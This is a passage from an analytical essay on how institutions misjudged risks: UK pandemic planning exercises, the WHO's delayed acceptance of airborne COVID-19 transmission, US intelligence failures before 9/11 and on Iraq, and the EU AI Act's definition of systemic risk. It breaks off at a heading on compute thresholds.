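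Planning for influenza had been sensible but incomplete. Experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next within a few days, which leaves contact tracers little time, so it made sense to concentrate on vaccines, antiviral drugs and hospital care.

The swine flu pandemic of 2009–10 seemed to support the approach too. An independent review by Deirdre Hine called the UK's response "proportionate and effective". But the virus had been mild, and Hine warned that a more severe one would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. She also worried that people would mistake worst-case scenarios for predictions. Swine flu made British planners more confident without testing the part of their model that later failed, much as the technology bust of 2001 had done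 for the Fed.

### What the exercises tested

In February 2016 officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, another coronavirus disease. The simulated outbreak began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak the year before. They drew up twelve actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

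The health department, which had commissioned the exercise, never assigned the actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant told the Inquiry that staff had partly completed some of them, but they did not finish the South Korean briefing or the quarantine plan. The association that represents English local councils, whose members would have had to help run any quarantine, did not learn until 2022 that Alice had taken place.

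Exercise Cygnus, held that October, was much larger. More than 950 people took part over three days, including staff from the health department and twelve other government departments. The simulation opened in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, with up to half the population affected and 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Because it started so late, participants could not practise stopping the virus early. Even so, its report concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons.

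Cygnus led to one challenge to the plans. Officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives overall. He refused, and they had to write new procedures for such decisions. Hunt, an outsider to medicine, had questioned something the specialists had accepted. But his challenge was about how to manage mass illness, and the exercise did not prompt him to ask whether the country could prevent it.

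Ministers came closer to that question in February 2017, when a Cabinet-level committee agreed that officials should consider whether keeping non-essential workers at home would slow transmission, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at "more radical measures". The government then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but the board's work plan that April left out all three. The committee never met again. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while many civil servants were preparing for the UK to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete.

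Several witnesses blamed this record on a shortage of staff. The shortage explains why work on social care was late, although the programme was already behind before preparations for leaving the EU intensified. It does not explain as well why the work plan never included restrictions on movement.

The design of the exercises was also a problem. Alice tested a version of the small scenario in the risk assessment, and Cygnus tested a version of the large one. No scenario covered a new disease at pandemic scale, so nobody rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

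### Groupthink and the advisory committees

Many witnesses blamed "groupthink", the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. They included the former prime minister David Cameron, the former chancellor George Osborne, Hunt and Whitty. Several of them had held high office while the plans were in force, and blaming groupthink conveniently spreads responsibility widely. Two witnesses rejected the explanation: Jenny Harries, head of the UK Health Security Agency, and Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on public health structures. Kirchhelle stressed that the system's weaknesses had been well known and that officials had failed to act on warnings.

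Hallett concluded that groupthink was at least partly responsible, but noted that the word only describes an outcome. She wrote that either nobody had thought of the missing measures or nobody could persuade enough other people to act. Her own evidence supports the second explanation, because the participants in Alice had thought of quarantine. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to Cameron in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment only "variably" to decide on prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014, and told the Inquiry he had begun to sound repetitive.

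Ocasio's account of attention channels helps explain why such warnings had little effect. Peter Horby, chairman of NERVTAG, the government's expert committee on new respiratory viruses, said the health department largely decided what the committee discussed. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the committee, said that assigned tasks left no time for the unexpected, and that she had assumed other groups were covering other matters. Jonathan Van-Tam, an earlier chairman, defended the arrangement because he thought an advisory committee should keep to the questions it was asked. His view is reasonable if officials know what to ask, but under this system advisers could correct officials' answers more easily than their choice of questions.

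Hallett found five main flaws in the risk assessment method. Officials relied on a single pandemic scenario, planned to deal with the effects of disease rather than prevent it, and treated emergencies as separate even though one could set off another. They also neglected long-term vulnerability, such as poor health and poverty, and did not connect the risks to the staff and equipment needed to deal with them. She recommended a wider range of scenarios and "red teams" of outsiders to challenge plans.

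Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, replied that her team had lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios and that nobody could plan for everything. But officials did not need a separate plan for each virus. One scenario for a severe respiratory disease with no vaccine or treatment would have led them to consider mass testing.

After SARS and MERS, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. Taiwan also expanded its testing rapidly when COVID-19 appeared. Authorities there believed they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure. Officials who had lived through different outbreaks drew different conclusions about the same threat, as the theory of shared mental models would predict. The comparison with Britain is imperfect because these places also had different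 laws, borders and health systems, though some of those differences resulted from the earlier outbreaks.

### February 2020

In November 2025 Hallett published the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, on the decisions governments took once the virus appeared. In her statement on the report, she called the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". By then, scientific advisers knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing more serious illness there than official figures showed.

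Hallett said all four governments knew that up to 80% of the population might catch the virus in a reasonable worst case, KION reported. Yet the Cabinet did not meet during the school holiday that month, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* adds that the health department had given "misleading assurances" about the country's readiness.

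The earlier plans may help explain how officials could know such a figure and remain calm. They had long worked with a scenario in which half the population fell ill and being well prepared meant being able to manage the deaths. Officials could sincerely tell a minister that the country was ready, and the minister could wrongly take this to mean that it could stop the disease.

The government announced a legally enforced lockdown on 23 March. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that officials had devised it "in real time", with no guidelines on when to use it. The Week reported modelling that suggests a lockdown a week earlier would have halved deaths in the first wave. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that the Inquiry also found that earlier voluntary measures might have made a lockdown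 unnecessary. Neither claim can be tested directly, and both depend on how people would have behaved. The criticism of the lost month is stronger, because the government could have used that time to expand testing, whatever it later decided about lockdowns.

### How a virus travels through the air

Once governments tried to slow the virus, their advice to the public depended on how it spread. A respiratory virus can reach another person in three ways. Drops from a cough or speech can land in the eyes, nose or mouth, people can pick up the virus by touch, or they can inhale it in aerosols, which are particles small enough to float.

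People breathe out particles of many sizes, and size largely determines how long each one stays in the air. In still air, a small ball of water falls at a steady speed of about

v = ρgd² / 18μ,

where d is its diameter, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the viscosity of air. Doubling the diameter makes the particle fall four times as fast. From a height of 1.5 metres, a particle 100 micrometres across (a tenth of a millimetre) lands in about five seconds. One of 30 micrometres takes about a minute, and one of 5 micrometres takes about half an hour. In a real room, evaporation shrinks the particles and air currents can keep them up for longer.

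*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) puts the boundary between falling drops and floating aerosols at about 100 micrometres. Health authorities had long put it at 5 micrometres, and a particle of that size is 8,000 times lighter than one of 100. The error seems to date from the 1960s, when tuberculosis was the only disease that specialists accepted as airborne. Tuberculosis has to reach the deepest part of the lungs, which only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres can do. The specialists apparently confused that limit with the size at which particles fall quickly.

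Aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are most concentrated near their source, so someone beside an infected person inhales more of them than someone across the room. We should therefore expect most infections to happen at close range whether the virus travels in drops or in aerosols.

### How droplets became the default

For most of recorded history, Western doctors blamed many epidemics on miasma, or foul air. In the nineteenth century, researchers showed that cholera spread through water and that doctors' unwashed hands caused childbed fever. Mosquitoes turned out to carry malaria. By 1910, researchers had ruled out foul air as the cause of several diseases once blamed on it.

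That year Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, published an influential book arguing that most infections came from close contact with other people. He found no evidence that air mattered much for most common diseases, and proposed discarding airborne infection as a working hypothesis. He also had a practical motive, because in his experience people who believed that infection floated in the air would not bother to guard against catching it by contact.

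Chapin knew of contrary results. A few years earlier, the microbiologist M. H. Gordon had set out culture plates in the empty House of Commons, gargled a broth of bacteria and recited Shakespeare. Bacteria grew on some plates more than 21 metres away. Chapin replied that germs weaken outside the body and that sprayed drops better explained why people nearby fell ill. This was a reasonable guess in 1910, but according to Jimenez and colleagues, his successors treated it as established and took the ease of infection at close range as proof that sprayed drops were the cause.

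The rules of probability show why this was a mistake. Evidence should change the odds between two theories as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if droplets) / P(evidence if aerosols).

Suppose a doctor starts at 9 to 1 in favour of droplets and then learns that a disease spreads mostly between people who are close together. Both theories predict this about equally well, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds stay at about 9 to 1. More observations of the same kind would do little to change them. A doctor who started at 9 to 1 in favour of aerosols would have just as little reason to change.

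The mistake affected how researchers interpreted their results. In a study linked to Alexander Langmuir, later head of epidemiology at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American military made its barracks less crowded, and disease fell. The researchers attributed transmission to droplets because they expected crowding to make no difference to an airborne disease. But spreading people out also reduces the amount of aerosol each person inhales.

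Proponents of airborne spread had to meet a far higher standard of evidence than proponents of spread by large droplets. To show that tuberculosis was airborne, William Wells, Robert Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a hospital ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month became infected. None became infected in a second group, which received the same air after ultraviolet light had killed the bacteria. Their result, published in 1962, was the first modern demonstration of airborne spread that specialists accepted for an important natural disease. A review that appeared around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic found no direct evidence that large droplets were the route of transmission for any disease.

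Specialists accepted measles and chickenpox as airborne only in the 1980s, after people had caught them without sharing a room with an infected person. A virus that spread through aerosols mainly at close range could hardly ever meet that standard.

The droplet rules lasted partly because they worked. Keeping a distance reduces exposure to aerosols as well as drops, and washing hands prevents infection by touch. Chapin's methods had reduced infections in a new hospital, and health workers could teach them easily. The rules failed where the droplet and airborne theories implied different precautions. Someone who sits three metres from an infected person for two hours in a stuffy room is safe from drops but not from aerosols. During the pandemic, schools spent heavily on plastic screens, which block drops, when opening windows would have done more to remove aerosols.

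### WHO's position from 2020 to 2024

WHO's first brief on the subject, on 27 March 2020, described droplet transmission as a risk within one metre of someone with symptoms such as coughing. The next day WHO declared on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne and treated claims that it was as misinformation. WHO's revised brief of 29 March, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), defined droplets as particles wider than 5 to 10 micrometres. By the formula above, a 10-micrometre particle takes about eight minutes to fall 1.5 metres.

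WHO replaced this brief on 9 July with *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020). That week, its infection-control lead, Benedetta Allegranzi, said that airborne spread in crowded and poorly ventilated places could not be ruled out, but that the evidence was "not definitive". Outbreaks in choirs, restaurants and fitness classes had suggested aerosol transmission. WHO answered that droplets and touch could also explain these outbreaks, as WHYY reported in *WHO: Aerosolized particles unlikely to be significant source of COVID-19 transmission*. This was true, but aerosols could also explain the close-range infections that WHO attributed to droplets.

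WHO then changed its advice in stages. In November 2020 it began to promote ventilation, which helps only against floating particles. In April 2021 it accepted that aerosols were important, but it avoided the word "airborne" until December, when it used the word on one of its web pages. The CDC followed a similar course. It posted an acknowledgement of airborne spread in September 2020, withdrew it three days later, and accepted in May 2021 that inhalation was important. By then researchers had documented infections between people in separate rooms of quarantine hotels, which droplets could not explain.

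In April 2024 WHO and four public health agencies, including the CDC, agreed on new terms. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) removes the size boundary. It defines airborne transmission as inhaling infectious particles at short or long range, and uses "direct deposition" for drops that land on the face.

### In defence of caution

Infection-control specialists had some evidence against airborne spread in March 2020. WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China in which nobody had reported airborne transmission. Many people had shared a room with an infected person and stayed healthy, and the virus seemed far less contagious than measles. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because investigators who trace close contacts will mostly find infections among close contacts. Jimenez and colleagues point out that lung tuberculosis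 spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19. They attribute the uneven pattern of infection to large differences in how much virus people breathe out. But researchers established much of this during the pandemic, so WHO did not have all of it in March 2020.

A wrong precaution would also have been costly. High-filtration masks were scarce, and hospitals had few rooms with the special ventilation used for airborne diseases. If every hospital had tried to obtain them at once, staff who performed the riskiest procedures might have gone without. In general a precaution is worth taking if

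p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the threat is real, L the loss the precaution would prevent and C its cost. When masks are scarce, C is high, and an official can reasonably ask for strong evidence before recommending them for everyone. Opening a window costs almost nothing, so even a small p would justify it. WHO could have told the public that airborne spread was possible, recommended ventilation, and reserved the best masks for hospitals. Scarcity can justify rationing, but it gave WHO no grounds to call airborne spread misinformation.

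The historical account has its own bias. Lidia Morawska, Linsey Marr, Jose Jimenez and several of their co-authors had argued publicly for airborne spread in 2020, and their paper describes the delay as possibly one of the largest errors in the history of public health. They began with sources they already knew and searched systematically only in English. They also looked for studies that contradicted their view, but a historian from the other side might have given more space to the successes of droplet precautions. Their bias matters more for their claims that officials resisted for reasons such as saving face or avoiding expense than for the physics, which anyone can check.

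The 2024 terminology is not fully independent confirmation either, because Yuguo Li, one of the paper's authors, co-chaired the expert group and five of his co-authors were members. The group did not resolve all of its disagreements, and WHO still considers it difficult to measure which route contributes most to a disease's spread. WHO planned further research before changing its infection-control guidance.

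## US intelligence before 11 September 2001 and before the Iraq war

The Federal Reserve, British pandemic planners and WHO each underestimated a danger. Institutions can also raise the alarm about a danger that does not exist, and the US intelligence agencies made both mistakes. On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist network, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Eighteen months later the United States invaded Iraq, after its agencies had wrongly concluded that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

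Official commissions with access to secret documents later studied both failures. Their findings are most useful when read together, because a reform that would have helped against al Qaeda could have made the mistake about Iraq worse. Officials who now treat frontier AI as a security matter could also miss a real threat or see one that does not exist.

### What the agencies knew in the summer of 2001

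The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathered intelligence abroad, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) dealt with terrorism at home. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, ran the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies, but he did not control their budgets.

Reports of a coming attack rose sharply in spring 2001 and peaked in early summer. The president's daily brief carried more than 40 articles relating to Bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report. Few of the threat reports gave a time, place or method, and most pointed to targets overseas.

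The government responded vigorously overseas. It closed its embassy in Yemen, moved warships out of port in Bahrain and mounted operations involving 20 countries against al Qaeda cells. Officials at home did much less. On 5 July Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, met representatives of the aviation, immigration, customs and other agencies. They left believing they could not send warnings to their field staff. An immigration official asked for a summary she could share but never received one.

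On 6 August 2001 the CIA gave President George W. Bush an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US", the first that year about a possible attack inside the country. It mentioned suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings, and about 70 FBI investigations. Bush told the 9/11 Commission he had found the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had repeated the FBI's figure, and nobody had checked what it was based on.

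The agencies also had information about the plot itself. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur. It learned that he had a US visa but did not tell the FBI or put him on the government's watchlist. In March a cable reported that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and nobody acted on it. In June 2001 a CIA analyst who knew about the visa attended a meeting where FBI agents asked about photographs from Kuala Lumpur. He did not share what he knew because he thought he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

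An FBI analyst worked this out in late August. The FBI then marked the search for Mihdhar as routine, which allowed 30 days for a response, and gave it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced agent wanted to help, but a colleague misunderstood the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations and told him he could not take part. Mihdhar and Hazmi were among the hijackers on 11 September.

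In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that Bin Laden might be sending students to flight schools. In August agents in Minneapolis investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers detained him for overstaying his visa. A Minneapolis supervisor told FBI headquarters he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and an agent there replied that this was not going to happen. CIA director George Tenet heard about Moussaoui on 23 August but considered it an FBI case, and the FBI's acting director did not hear about him until 11 September.

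A CIA official on loan to the FBI explained the gap by saying that the CIA played a "zone defense", in which staff watched a region and could lose interest in a suspect who left it. The FBI followed individuals, but only once it had a case on them. Neither agency covered foreigners who entered the United States to attack it. Ocasio's theory would lead us to expect this, since how the work was organised determined what staff thought it was their job to notice.

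### Imagination, policy, capabilities and management

In a later chapter, *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the Commission grouped the failures under four headings, one of which was "imagination". That label is slightly misleading, because several officials had imagined an attack with aircraft. In 1998 Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Military planners considered rehearsing the crash of a hijacked airliner into the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from preparing for war in Korea.

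In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the possible threats. They wrote that it was unlikely because dead hijackers could not negotiate for the release of prisoners. They assumed that hijackers wanted to bargain.

After Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the agencies had developed a method for dealing with such possibilities. Analysts would imagine how an enemy might strike, list the telltale signs, collect intelligence on those signs and prepare defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied this method to attacks using aircraft. The Commission thought that if it had, analysts would soon have realised that terrorists would need a suicide pilot who could fly a large jet. They could then have asked the FBI to report suspicious flight students, and the people who received the news from Phoenix and Minneapolis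 would have understood why it mattered.

Officials had never settled how serious a threat al Qaeda posed. It had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 2001. The agencies' last joint estimate on terrorism before the attacks, in 1997, mentioned Bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda. Earlier success had also encouraged complacency. Prosecutors convicted the 1993 World Trade Center bombers, and the 9/11 Commission (2004) concluded that the convictions obscured the need to examine the new threat. Even Clarke, who asked a week before the attacks whether the government thought al Qaeda was "a big deal", wrote of hundreds of deaths, not thousands.

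The US government's capabilities dated largely from the Cold War, and its air defences faced outward, towards planes from overseas. Management was also poor. In December 1998 CIA director George Tenet wrote to senior officials that "we are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

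### How the agencies built the estimate on Iraq

In September 2002 a senator asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. These estimates are the agencies' most authoritative joint judgements and usually take months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, had mobile factories for biological weapons, and could build a nuclear bomb by the end of the decade. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

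Bush appointed the WMD Commission in February 2004 under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements.

According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, it was reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq had hidden weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons, deceived United Nations inspectors and, in 1998, stopped their work. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies had also discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought. The analysts' error was to start presuming that Iraq had weapons and requiring proof that it did not. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable informant could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

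In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for rockets. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Army's rocket specialists sided with the CIA because the specifications seemed too exacting for a rocket. But they had not checked the specifications of the Iraqi rocket or the Italian one it copied.

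Because of other purchases and activity, the Department of Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA said it would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. Each therefore rejected or discounted the other's main reason, but the estimate recorded their shared conclusion as the view of "most agencies".

The chemical judgement rested on a chain of inferences from satellite images. Analysts saw a type of tanker truck at Iraqi depots and inferred that it was there for chemical weapons. From the number of sightings they inferred that the army already had such weapons in its supply system, and from this that Iraq had restarted production. The Commission called this "layering", because analysts built each judgement on the last without carrying its uncertainty forward. Suppose each of the three inferences has an 80% chance of being right if the one before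 it is right. The chance that all three are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51,

hardly better than a coin toss, although each step looks fairly safe by itself. In fact the first inference was wrong. The activity was ordinary maintenance and supply work.

The apparent increase in truck movements was also doubtful. Satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and many analysts did not know this. If a satellite photographs a depot twice as often, analysts will see about twice as many trucks even if nothing on the ground has changed. They needed to compare the number of trucks per image, but for some depots they had too few earlier images to do so.

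Nearly all the information on mobile biological factories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. A senior analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports pushed them the other way. The biological and chemical judgements seemed to support each other, but both were wrong partly because of the same false reports.

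Finally, analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, and intelligence officers dismissed this as disinformation. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called it a probable "cover story". The odds rule from the dispute over airborne spread applies here too. Suppose a search would find nothing 80% of the time if Iraq were hiding weapons, and every time if it had none. Each empty search should multiply the odds in favour of weapons by 0.8. An analyst who starts 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) should be about 75% confident (2.9 to 1) after five independent empty searches. Iraq's skill at hiding things made an empty search weak evidence against weapons, but did not make it evidence for them.

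The Commission found no analyst who had changed a judgement under political pressure. However, it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to a quotation in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought it "strains credulity" that analysts felt no pressure, given the haste, the many dissents and the separate intelligence operation that political appointees set up at the Department of Defense. Analysts might not have noticed pressure to conclude what they already believed. But pressure explains the haste and the overconfident wording better than it explains the belief in hidden weapons, which was already years old.

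### Did the first failure contribute to the second?

The agencies may have overreacted to the threat from Iraq because they had just missed an attack, and some evidence fits this. Analysts told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards worst-case assumptions because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had, but readers of the estimate were not told this. The Counterterrorist Center also wrote a paper on possible links between Iraq and al Qaeda in a deliberately aggressive, "dot-connecting" style, though it told readers it was doing so.

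Most of the beliefs about Iraq, however, were older than the attacks. In *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, Pollack recalls that the 2002 estimate accurately reflected what analysts had been telling him and other Clinton administration officials for years. His account doesn't fully hold for the nuclear judgement, since in December 2000 the agencies still thought Iraq had taken no major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. The aluminium tubes changed their minds, but the dispute about those also began before the attacks, earlier in 2001. The extra satellite coverage followed from a study done in 2000.

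Analysts had underestimated Iraq before the Gulf War, and of their earlier failures this one most clearly influenced them. In 2002 they worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". So a missed threat did contribute to the false alarm, but it was not the attacks of 11 September.

Those attacks probably had more effect on the politicians who read the estimate. Anyone who believes that a missed threat could kill thousands of people will act on a lower probability. This would explain why evidence that had justified sanctions and inspections in the 1990s seemed to justify an invasion in 2003. This is an inference, because the Silberman–Robb Commission could not examine the politicians' decisions.

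The two failures also called for different remedies. After the 2001 attacks, reformers wanted agencies to share more information. On Iraq, most analysts already knew their colleagues' views and agreed with them. Western intelligence services had exchanged reports without identifying their sources, so several services could appear to confirm a story that came from a single person. In 2004 Congress put a new director over all the intelligence agencies and created a national centre for counterterrorism. The same law required the agencies to have "red teams" or similar groups to challenge prevailing views, which better addressed the problem in the Iraq case.

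### Signals, noise and hindsight

Any list of missed warnings is open to the objection that they became obvious only afterwards. Roberta Wohlstetter made this argument in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which distinguished signals, which pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant and misleading reports around them. Signals are easy to pick out after the event but ambiguous beforehand. The 9/11 Commission quoted her at the start of its assessment. Clarke told the commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of threat warnings.

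Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, as he recalls in *Hindsight bias*. He tested the idea in experiments published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). In one, people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff did not tell the first group how the war ended, and he told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened. On average, the first group gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21% and 38%.

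At most one of the four reported outcomes could be true, yet each seemed more predictable to the people who believed it. Learning real facts about the war therefore can't explain the effect. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

Later researchers have had mixed results replicating the work. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success in 2021, with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them in 2025. The size of the bias in any particular inquiry is therefore uncertain. But Wohlstetter's point about noise would hold even without this bias, because investigators, unlike officials at the time, know which reports to look for.

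The Phoenix memo now reads like a prediction of the attacks, but its author was more worried about bombs on planes, and the Commission doubted that prompt action on it would have uncovered the plot. Petersen (2017), in *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program*, reports that the judge Richard Posner rejected "lack of imagination" as a cause because the attack was unprecedented. The last successful hijacking of an American airliner had been in 1986. Tenet argued that even if the agencies had caught Mihdhar and Hazmi, al Qaeda would have replaced them and attacked later, but the Commission thought that detaining the two men might have derailed the plan.

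Some criticisms rely on hindsight more than others. It is unfair to expect an official to have picked the Phoenix memo out of thousands of reports. But the CIA knew in January 2000 that a man it was tracking as a suspected terrorist had a US visa, and that was reason enough to tell the FBI about him, even without knowing about the plot.

### The warnings that officials rightly ignored

Inquiries also choose their cases by outcome. They follow a disaster, so they collect warnings that proved correct and seldom count the similar ones that came to nothing. A small calculation shows how much this can hide. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 warnings, of which 1 in 100 is real. Its screening process catches 90% of the real ones but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then flags 90 of the 100 real warnings and 990 of the 9,900 false ones, so the share of flagged warnings that are real is

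90 / (90 + 990) ≈ 0.083,

or about 8%. Staff who investigate every flagged warning will find nothing eleven times out of twelve, even though the screen is fairly accurate, because real threats are so rare to begin with. If only 1 warning in 10,000 were real, fewer than 1 in 1,000 flagged warnings would be.

The screen also dismisses 8,920 warnings, including 10 real ones. If one of these 10 leads to a disaster, investigators will find a warning on file that an official dismissed. They will probably not examine the 8,910 warnings that officials were right to dismiss. The assumption that made the official miss the real warning may have saved the agency a great deal of wasted work on false ones.

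Suppose the agency responds by making its screen more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of real warnings but wrongly flags 20% of the others. It now misses 1 real warning instead of 10, but false alarms double to 1,980, and fewer than 5% of flagged warnings are real. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm would each do, and on whether staff can still investigate properly with nearly twice as many cases.

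Responding to a justified alarm can leave less money and attention for later threats. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda members, and an American customs officer caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives from Canada to attack Los Angeles airport. The news was on every evening broadcast, and for a few weeks the FBI, local police and airports shared information as they had not done before. This suggests that a named suspect at home, together with existing worries about computer failures at the new year, could produce publicity and cooperation that secret warnings did not produce in 2001. But according to Petersen, the effort used up the Counterterrorist Center's funds for 2000. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit thought his tired staff might have let up afterwards, in the weeks when they lost track of Mihdhar.

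The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures cannot be eliminated. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) summarises his reasons: evidence is often ambiguous, officials have too little time, and reforms that prevent one kind of error often encourage another. Betts also thought that the worst mistakes usually lay with the leaders who used intelligence, whose policies limited what they were willing to see. In *Two Faces of Intelligence Failure* (2007), he compared the attacks of 11 September with the Iraq estimate.

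Betts is right that no agency can avoid every failure, but agencies can still reduce the number. Moving the threshold for an alarm only trades false alarms for missed threats, or the reverse, while better information can reduce both. If the rocket specialists had looked up the specifications of Iraq's rockets, or the analysts had known how many more photographs the satellites were taking, the case for an Iraqi weapons programme would have been weaker, and the agencies would have been no more likely to miss a real one. The CIA could have told the FBI about Mihdhar's visa in a single message.

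## How EU law defines systemic risk from AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive law on AI, requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", a term it defines more narrowly than it is defined in finance. The Act writes a shared mental model of the risk into law, and companies and officials have to work with it whether or not they agree.

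The Act originally covered risky uses of AI in particular sectors. As ChatGPT quickly gained users during the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These rules make each developer, or "provider", responsible for the risks of its own model. A provider therefore starts with its model and then considers the model's wider effects, whereas a financial stability authority starts with the banks and the links between them.

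### Risks specific to the most capable models

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, to the companies that build products on the model and to their customers.

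None of these conditions requires a system to collapse. A model that helped terrorists make a weapon could meet all three, even if no failure spread from one part of a system to another. Ten banks could bring down a market by following the same bad advice from mediocre models, but that risk would not meet the first condition.

Which risks the definition covers depends on how the word "specific" is read. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) consider three readings in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The strictest would count only kinds of risk that older models do not pose at all, which would exclude even cyberattacks. The loosest would count any risk from a capability that advanced models have, such as writing text, even if older models have it too. They would prefer a looser rule, but conclude that the law supports a middle reading, in which a risk counts if it is significantly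 greater in the most advanced models.

Suppose older models create a 10% yearly chance of a €1 billion loss from biased hiring and a 0.1% yearly chance of a €10 billion cyberattack. The newest models raise these chances to 11% and 0.5%. The expected yearly loss rises from €100 million to €110 million for biased hiring, and from €10 million to €50 million for the cyberattack. On the middle reading, the cyberattack is a systemic risk because its expected loss has grown fivefold, while biased hiring is not, even though its expected loss is still more than twice as large.

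This reading makes some sense, because restricting only new models will not help much if older ones are nearly as dangerous. But the reading measures how much a risk has grown, and a risk can threaten a whole society without having grown recently.

### The compute threshold

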